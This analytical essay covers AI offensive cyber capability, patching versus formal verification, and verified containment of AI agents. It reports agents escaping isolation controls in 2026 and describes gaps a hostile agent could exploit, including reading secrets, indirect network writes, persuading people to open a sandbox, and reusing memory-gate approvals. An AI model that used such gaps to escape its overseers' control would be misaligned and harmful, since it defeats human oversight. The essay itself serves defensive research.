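*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) notes that serious attacks often need a chain of several flaws, so fixing one can be enough to stop them. An intruder inside a network also has to avoid detection at every step. If intrusions took 32 steps, each with a 2% chance of detection, defenders would detect about 48% of them before the end (1 − 0.98<sup>32</sup>).

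### How capable are AI attackers?

AISI estimates how long a cyber task, measured in human expert time, models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a new trend, and its tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models.

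AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models began without a password and had to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division.

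Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

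Help Net Security lists the test's limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one Windows security feature. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. The network used no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company.

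The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about attacking skill, because a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But the results don't set a minimum success rate against a company whose staff might notice the intruder and respond.

Real attacks are increasing as well. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Greater awareness may explain part of the rise. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said recent attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, but AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

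### How much time do defenders have?

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and ban people who abuse it, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on cyber ranges.

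A newer estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range. Barry compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. This index differs from AISI's tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by AISI and its American counterpart, tested another open-weight model. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. Yet it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first success by a closed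 model. That success rate may be enough for a criminal who can attack many companies.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Suppose defenders find a flaw as soon as a new closed model makes that possible, and attackers need an open-weight model that arrives *L* months later. If the repair takes *R* months to reach users, then

months of exposure = *R* − *L*, or zero if *R* is less than *L*

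| Time for the repair to reach users | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |
| 24 months | 20 months exposed | 17 months exposed |

A quick repair beats the attackers in either case. Three extra months of lag make little difference to a slow one, so its owner would gain far more by speeding up the repair.

The quick repair leaves a smaller safety margin than the table suggests. If finding, reviewing and reporting the flaw takes three months before the repair begins, the whole process takes six months, and a four-month lag leaves users exposed for two. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. Attempts to exploit Heartbleed began within 24 hours of its disclosure. If the patch becomes public after one month and takes two more to reach users, some users may be exposed for those two months, no matter how far behind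 open-weight models are.

Attackers can sometimes use closed models too. Galois reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system serving Monterrey, Mexico. A device that takes 24 months to repair will also face much stronger attackers by the end of that period. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the doubling time AISI gives, it would grow about 34-fold over those 24 months.

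The NCSC wants organisations to address vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Will software run out of flaws?

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that attackers will lead "at least for a while", because attack is structurally easier than defence and many industries are slow to repair their systems. It predicts that a teenager with a few hundred dollars will eventually be able to match what a national government could do in 2018. It also cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who holds the contrary view that AI will help defenders much more than attackers.

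Green has predicted that major software will probably run out of remotely exploitable bugs within about two years. He worries that police and intelligence agencies, no longer able to break into devices, will then press companies to build in backdoors. His forecast and the post's could both be right, because Firefox and the iPhone could become very hard to attack while hospitals still run equipment that nobody can update.

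Green's forecast depends on whether defenders can exhaust the supply of useful flaws. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* argues that the supply is limited, because Mythos found a single 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD when it might have found a thousand if the supply were endless. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, adds that AI can search software far more thoroughly than fuzzing did. Defenders could eventually find nearly every flaw, and could search new code before releasing it.

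In the curl case described earlier, Mythos found only one vulnerability before the project fixed 18, which is a reason for caution. Stronger models may also find subtler flaws that today's models can't recognise. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier treats the number and subtlety of the remaining flaws as unknowns that will help decide whether attackers or defenders win.

Developers also keep adding flaws, perhaps faster now that AI writes so much code. If they add *a* flaws a month and defenders remove a share *r* of the existing ones each month, the number eventually settles at

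*a* / *r*

If developers add 10 flaws a month and defenders remove 20% of the existing flaws each month, the total levels off at 50. If developers produce twice as much code of the same quality, it levels off at 100 unless defenders remove a larger share each month. Chauvin's suggestion matters because searching code before release reduces the number of new flaws. Green's prediction is more plausible for the core of a phone's operating system, which changes more slowly than most applications.

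### Patching, proving and rewriting

Galois thinks patching is a losing strategy, however good AI becomes at it. Mozilla used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois takes this as a warning of what attackers could find, but it also shows how quickly a well-staffed developer can repair its software. Ammann's version of the argument is stronger. She says better models help both sides find flaws about equally, but only defenders then have to test repairs, make them work with old systems and keep within limits on downtime.

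If a program were proved never to read or write outside its memory, its owner could install one verified version instead of a series of patches. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Rewriting code in a memory-safe language would prevent most of these errors without a full proof, so proof is most useful for the other 30% of vulnerabilities and for the unsafe code that such languages still need. Galois calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", but this goes too far because verified software can still have flaws in parts the proof doesn't cover, as lean-zip did in its parser and runtime.

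Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more optimistic. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) summarises his view that AI-assisted verification will let developers find flaws before attackers can use them. His examples include verified versions of the program that executes Ethereum's contracts. This software is a favourable example because it is fairly small, has a precise public description and controls money that attackers could steal immediately. Buterin accepts that a proof can rest on false assumptions or miss flaws in hardware and connected systems. He also worries that AI will produce vast amounts of code that nobody understands.

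Chlipala goes further in *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*. He proposes that developers keep the specification rather than the code, and regularly regenerate the program from it, much as they now recompile source code. If researchers discover a new way for programs to leak secrets, developers would add a requirement against it and regenerate everything. He thinks the tools may take a few years, after which regenerating a large program could cost about as much as a software subscription does today.

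Chlipala tests the idea by imagining two rival contractors. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it, however unhelpful. The first contractor therefore has to exclude everything the customer would reject. Ordinary English is too vague for this. In one of his examples, a vending machine must dispense a product when a customer inserts "payment equal to the cost", so a hostile contractor could build a machine that keeps the money of anyone who pays a penny too much. Chlipala concludes that only a formal specification would let people regenerate code without checking it each time.

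Mobile phones and web applications support his case, since developers built both largely from scratch within a few years, without AI. But those developers were serving new markets. Regenerating existing software runs into the problem of unwritten requirements described earlier, and every new version has to reach users just as a patch does. In reply, Chlipala worries that a rush to harden old programs could use up the effort that better methods need.

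### What proofs do not speed up

Many existing verified programs have few users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified library for encrypted connections that took ten years to develop. Far more people use the unverified OpenSSL, partly because applications written for OpenSSL must be rewritten to use miTLS. The verified compiler CompCert and the verified operating system kernel seL4 are mostly limited to a few safety-critical uses. Code compiled with CompCert can run more slowly than code from other compilers, which use unverified optimisations. Mozilla did adopt verified encryption code for Firefox, but had trouble fitting the generated code to its own coding style.

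AI could help with all of these problems by matching old interfaces, proving that faster code is correct and repairing proofs after a change. It helps less when an owner doesn't want to replace software that works, because the owner bears the cost and risk of the change immediately, while the benefit is preventing an attack that might never have happened.

Size may be another obstacle. The same essay uses limited data from earlier projects to suggest that the effort of proof grows with the square of a program's length *n*. With seL4 as the reference, this gives

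person-years ≈ 20 × (*n* / 10,000)²

A program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years to verify, or 200 if AI made people ten times as productive. The Linux kernel, with about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years without AI. The speed-up the essay considers most plausible for the next few years, 3 to 10 times, now looks too cautious given how little the SymCrypt proofs cost per line. The assumption that effort grows with the square of a program's length may also be too pessimistic for programs that teams can prove in separate parts. But nobody has yet shown that either improvement holds for a program of millions of lines.

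Some equipment is hard to update, even when a proof about the new software is easy to produce. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes energy systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet, and older industrial equipment that can't support modern security controls. A manufacturer may also need a regulator's approval before it updates a medical device. A proof might give the regulator better evidence, but it doesn't change the rules on who must review the update or how long the review takes.

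Maintainers' time is limited too. They had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early November. Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show how many users have installed them. A verified replacement may take longer to review than a patch, because a maintainer has to understand the specification and be able to change the program later.

Many attacks don't depend on a coding mistake. In the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. Verified software could prevent some of the attacks that exploit applications and remote services, but it can't stop an employee from giving a password to an impostor.

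### Who should pay?

Verification of widely used open-source software has a free-rider problem. If someone verified OpenSSL, millions of organisations would benefit, but none would gain enough to justify paying for the whole project. Public agencies and charities could fund the work instead.

ARIA offered £20 million in 2026 for teams that use AI to verify critical software. Ammann explains that projects will run in eight-week sprints so that teams can adjust their goals as models improve, and that independent testers will attack the results in every sprint. Applicants also had to explain how the people who need the software would come to use it. That condition addresses the problem that kept miTLS and seL4 from spreading.

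*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* distinguishes a high-risk effort to make AI capable of verifying programs of over a million lines from a safer effort to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. Its candidates for the safer effort include SQLite, a database with 156,000 lines, and Firecracker, a 50,000-line program that Amazon uses to keep its cloud customers' programs apart. Judging by the results of 2026, funders could now try to get such programs verified without waiting for a breakthrough, if the maintainers want the result.

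*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes spending more on people, through an international fellowship, a two-to-three-month online course for software engineers, and specialists to work inside companies and city governments. It also recommends libraries of specifications that many projects could reuse, and bounties for soundness bugs. Chlipala replied that university research groups already train such experts better than AI safety fellowships do. He runs such a group and invited funders to contact him, but training people seems a sensible use of money when specifications and reviewers are scarcer than proofs.

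### Should only defenders get the strongest models?

Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use a new model. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners and selected open-source developers. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but the company plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

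The case for such programmes depends on flaws becoming harder to find as defenders remove the easy ones. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* argues that a head start would then give defenders a large advantage, because attackers who later get a comparable model would be searching software that defenders had already cleaned. Unrestricted release would give both sides the model on the same day, but only defenders would have to install repairs. The programmes can also protect non-members, such as people who update Firefox and get Mozilla's repairs.

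Critics can object that the companies choose who gets protection, and can most easily choose large American organisations. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* doesn't discuss these programmes, but it stresses that banks, hospitals and telephone companies in Morocco, India and Mexico will face the same attacks. Many of these institutions use local software that no Glasswing partner will search. Safeguards on the public models can also hinder legitimate defenders, because a request to write an exploit looks much the same whether the user wants to test a repair or break into a bank.

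Restricting access to models also gives defenders only a short head start over attackers, about 4 to 7 months if open-weight models catch up in that time. Defenders waste much of it if reports of flaws wait in a queue. Developers would therefore do best to give early access to those who can get fixes to many users quickly, and to pay for reviewers and maintainers at the same time. A hospital that can't update its scanners gains little from a longer list of their flaws, and would benefit more from help disconnecting them from the internet or replacing them.

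## Can verified software help to contain other AI systems?

Organisations also have to protect their computers from the AI agents they run themselves. In 2026 some of these agents got past the ordinary controls meant to isolate them. One proposal is to verify the software around the most capable systems, using proofs written by AI systems that people trust more or can check. An older model could write the proofs, and several proof kernels could check them. The newer model would then run behind limits that don't depend on its goals. Tegmark and Omohundro call this a "security mindset", in which designers assume the AI system may be an adversary.

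### A verified sandbox

The comments on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* propose the sandbox requirement mentioned earlier, that no program inside can write to a file outside. If nothing else changes the file in the meantime, this means that for every program *p* inside and every file *f* outside,

contents of *f* after *p* runs = contents of *f* before *p* runs

The theorem covers every possible program, including any code an AI agent might write, so proving it doesn't require knowing anything about the agent's aims or abilities.

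Suppose the sandbox is a virtual machine, an imitation computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor decides which parts of the real computer's memory and disc it can use. The proof needs an invariant, such as "the virtual machine can change only what belongs to it". Several kinds of step could break it:

- **The program writes to memory.** The processor looks up each address in a table kept by the hypervisor. The table must list only the virtual machine's own memory, and the program must be unable to alter it.
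- **The program asks the hypervisor to save something.** Suppose the virtual disc has 1,000 blocks, numbered from 0, and the hypervisor stores block *n* in block 5,000 + *n* of the real disc. It has to check that *n* is less than 1,000. Without that check, a request to save block 1,000 would overwrite block 6,000, which belongs to somebody else.
- **A device writes to memory.** A network card can copy incoming data into memory without going through the processor, so the hardware must restrict where it writes.

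The operating system inside the virtual machine needs no proof, because the theorem holds even if everything inside is hostile. But the prover must model the hypervisor, any operating system the hypervisor relies on, and the hardware. This can involve a lot of software. For example, KVM, a widely used hypervisor, is part of the Linux kernel.

If the proof covered the whole machine, people wouldn't have to trust separate specifications of Linux or KVM. However, the commenter who proposed this requirement says that nobody has released a full machine-readable model of any hardware in production use. DeepMind's proof about Signal needed a model of the instructions that one program used. A sandbox proof would also need models of the processor's memory protection and attached devices.

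### What the sandbox theorem leaves out

The requirement restricts only writing, so an agent could obey it and still read a file of passwords. Preventing that requires proving a second theorem, which states that nothing the agent can observe depends on the secrets outside. This theorem would also have to cover side channels such as timing.

Network access is harder to deal with. An agent might send a request to an outside server, which then changes a file on the agent's behalf. If the requirement covers such indirect changes, hardly any useful network connection could satisfy it. If it doesn't, the agent can obey it while attacking the server.

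A reply to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* shows why it is hard to prove that permitted messages are harmless. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the prover would need a model of every system the requests could reach. It is much easier to prove that a program is itself secure, because its developers have the code and can decide what it should do.

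An agent could also persuade someone to copy a file out or open the sandbox. The owner must be able to change the settings, so the theorem has to permit changes the owner makes, even for a bad reason. The protection is strongest when very little has to leave the sandbox, as with an agent whose proofs go straight to a checker.

### Protecting an agent's memory

Researchers have already proved a narrower kind of containment. An agent that saves notes from the web may pick up false information that does no harm until much later. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that limits what such notes can do.

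Suppose an agent saves a fraudster's account number from a web page, and a month later its user asks it to pay a builder. A second model with no tools searches the untrusted notes. The main model can't read the number and receives only a handle, a label that stands for it. If it tries to pay using the handle, a confirmation gate displays the exact number, where it came from and the user's original instruction. The payment goes ahead only if the user or a checker model approves the number.

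Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this system. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one approved, character for character, for that tool. The second compares two runs that start the same way, with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted notes:

same display and decisions at the gate ⟹ same behaviour by the agent

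Hidden notes can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays. Both theorems hold for any strategy the main model follows, whatever its intentions.

Both theorems do depend on the user's approvals. If the user approves the fraudster's number, the payment satisfies both. An approval also isn't tied to a particular time or purpose. Once the user has approved the builder's account for the payment tool, a hostile model could send the same amount again the following week without asking.

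Jiang and colleagues tested planted memories with AI models operating the gate, and no attacks succeeded. They used Lean to check the core theorems for a single user, but not their results about memory shared between users. The Lean files are available only on request, which makes independent checking harder.

### Proving which model replied

People who rely on tests of a model also need to know that it is the model they are using. A provider could quietly substitute a cheaper one, or an intruder could alter its replies. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof of a claim like this:

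*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *W* is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), *F* is the calculation and *y* is the result. The provider publishes a commitment, a file that fixes the weights without revealing them. Anyone can then check a proof against the commitment.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). On one H100 graphics processor, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes and took 17 to 21 seconds to check. The commitment took 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

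Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this is still good progress, because such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model.

A provider could reduce the cost by committing to all its replies and then proving a random 1% of them, which would add about 72% to its computing. If an intruder had altered 300 replies, the chance of catching at least one would be

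1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

But a single altered reply would go undetected 99% of the time, so random checks are better at catching a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model than at catching an intruder who changes one important answer.

#### What FlashProve does not establish

In *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, Solberg (2026) points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given piece of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models often make between likely words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if it were simply a shorter reply. Solberg's system covers whole replies, including the random choices. However, its proofs are larger, at about 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and about 20,000 of them would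 reveal a secret model's weights.

FlashProve also uses whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in a model's usual arithmetic can vary with the order in which the computer does the calculations. It tested a compressed version of the model. The compressed version's top prediction differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof is about a stand-in for the model that providers normally run.

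Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking random parts of the normal calculation instead. If half the parts are wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss them is 2<sup>−105</sup>. A provider that could try to cheat 2<sup>64</sup> times would have at most a 2<sup>−41</sup> chance of success. But the default settings give no guarantee against a provider that gets just under half of the calculation wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation.

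Anthropic also acknowledges that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code may not all match. The release includes a slow checker written in Lean, which agreed with the faster C++ checker on every test proof. The program that produces the proofs isn't formally verified. A bug in it couldn't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it might expose the secret weights.

Even a complete proof wouldn't show that a reply is safe. If a model gives dangerous advice, FlashProve can only confirm which model gave it.

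### Is proof the only path to control?

Tegmark and Omohundro want to go much further. In their paper's title, they call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities at or above human level). They argue that a hostile AI system will probably find any weakness that nobody has ruled out, but that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

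The paper itself makes a narrower claim, that proof is the only path that *guarantees* control. This is more convincing, since training and testing can reduce a risk but can't guarantee its absence. But a system can be safe even if nobody has proved it, so the lack of a proof doesn't mean that an AI system will escape control.

Some of the proposed proofs are about the container an AI system runs in. For example, a graphics processor might run only programs that come with a proof that they obey certain rules. Other proofs are about the system's behaviour, such as a proof that it never lies. People can prove that a container works even if the system inside is completely unpredictable, but to prove something about the system's behaviour they have to understand what it will do.

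Tegmark and Omohundro accept that large neural networks are probably too messy to verify directly. They would use a network to discover a method, turn the method into ordinary code, and verify and run that code instead. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Unlike addition, though, a property such as "never lies" has no obvious specification.

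Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. Young cites unfinished work showing that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This alone doesn't make verification impractical, because engineers routinely check chip designs by solving logic problems that are also NP-complete in general. Omohundro makes the related point in his reply to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, only those they have designed to be verifiable.

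In the same discussion, Omohundro says he is focused on making infrastructure safe from AI attacks. Another participant considers this a useful supplement to alignment but only a partial solution, since a hostile AI system could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger to come before it exists.

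### Harm that nobody can model

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

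He thinks even an approximate model is out of reach for the threats that worry people most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a true statement can mislead and people disagree about what counts as misinformation. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that understanding the biology well enough would take roughly a thousand years of progress. He welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

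According to one reply, Dickson attacked a stronger proposal than researchers had made. They had suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and people could state that rule exactly and prove that the machine follows it. This answers part of the objection, but the proof would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

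Omohundro also replies that the physical laws behind everyday life are known and that engineers have formal models of their own fields. Another participant objects that those models often depend on measurements and local approximations, and that nobody could use the basic laws alone to work out in detail how water freezes. Containment depends more on whether engineers have a reliable model of the particular system than on whether they can derive that model from physics.

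Dickson's last objection is that people can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they reach over the internet. FlashProve partly addresses this for chatbots by tying a result to particular weights, but physical machines would still need inspection.

### ARIA's revised aims

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has moved towards systems that engineers can already model. Under the plan Ammann published in May 2026, it is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified work and help people review the specifications. It aims to extend the methods beyond cybersecurity to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices before it ends in late 2027.

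One design in the plan applies the guard described earlier to physical equipment. A monitor watches the main controller, which could be a neural network, and a backup controller can take over. The proof covers the behaviour of all three parts together.

Ammann also wants AI systems to find "certificates", which are hard to discover but much easier to check. For a power grid, a certificate could be a number *V*, calculated from the state of the grid, that meets two conditions:

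*V*(next state) ≤ *V*(present state), and *V* ≥ 10 in every dangerous state

If *V* starts at 6, it can never reach 10, so the grid never enters a dangerous state. The conclusion is only as reliable as the model that predicts the grid's next state, but engineers can test that model against measurements from the real grid. Nobody has a comparable model of how a conversation might persuade someone to open a sandbox.
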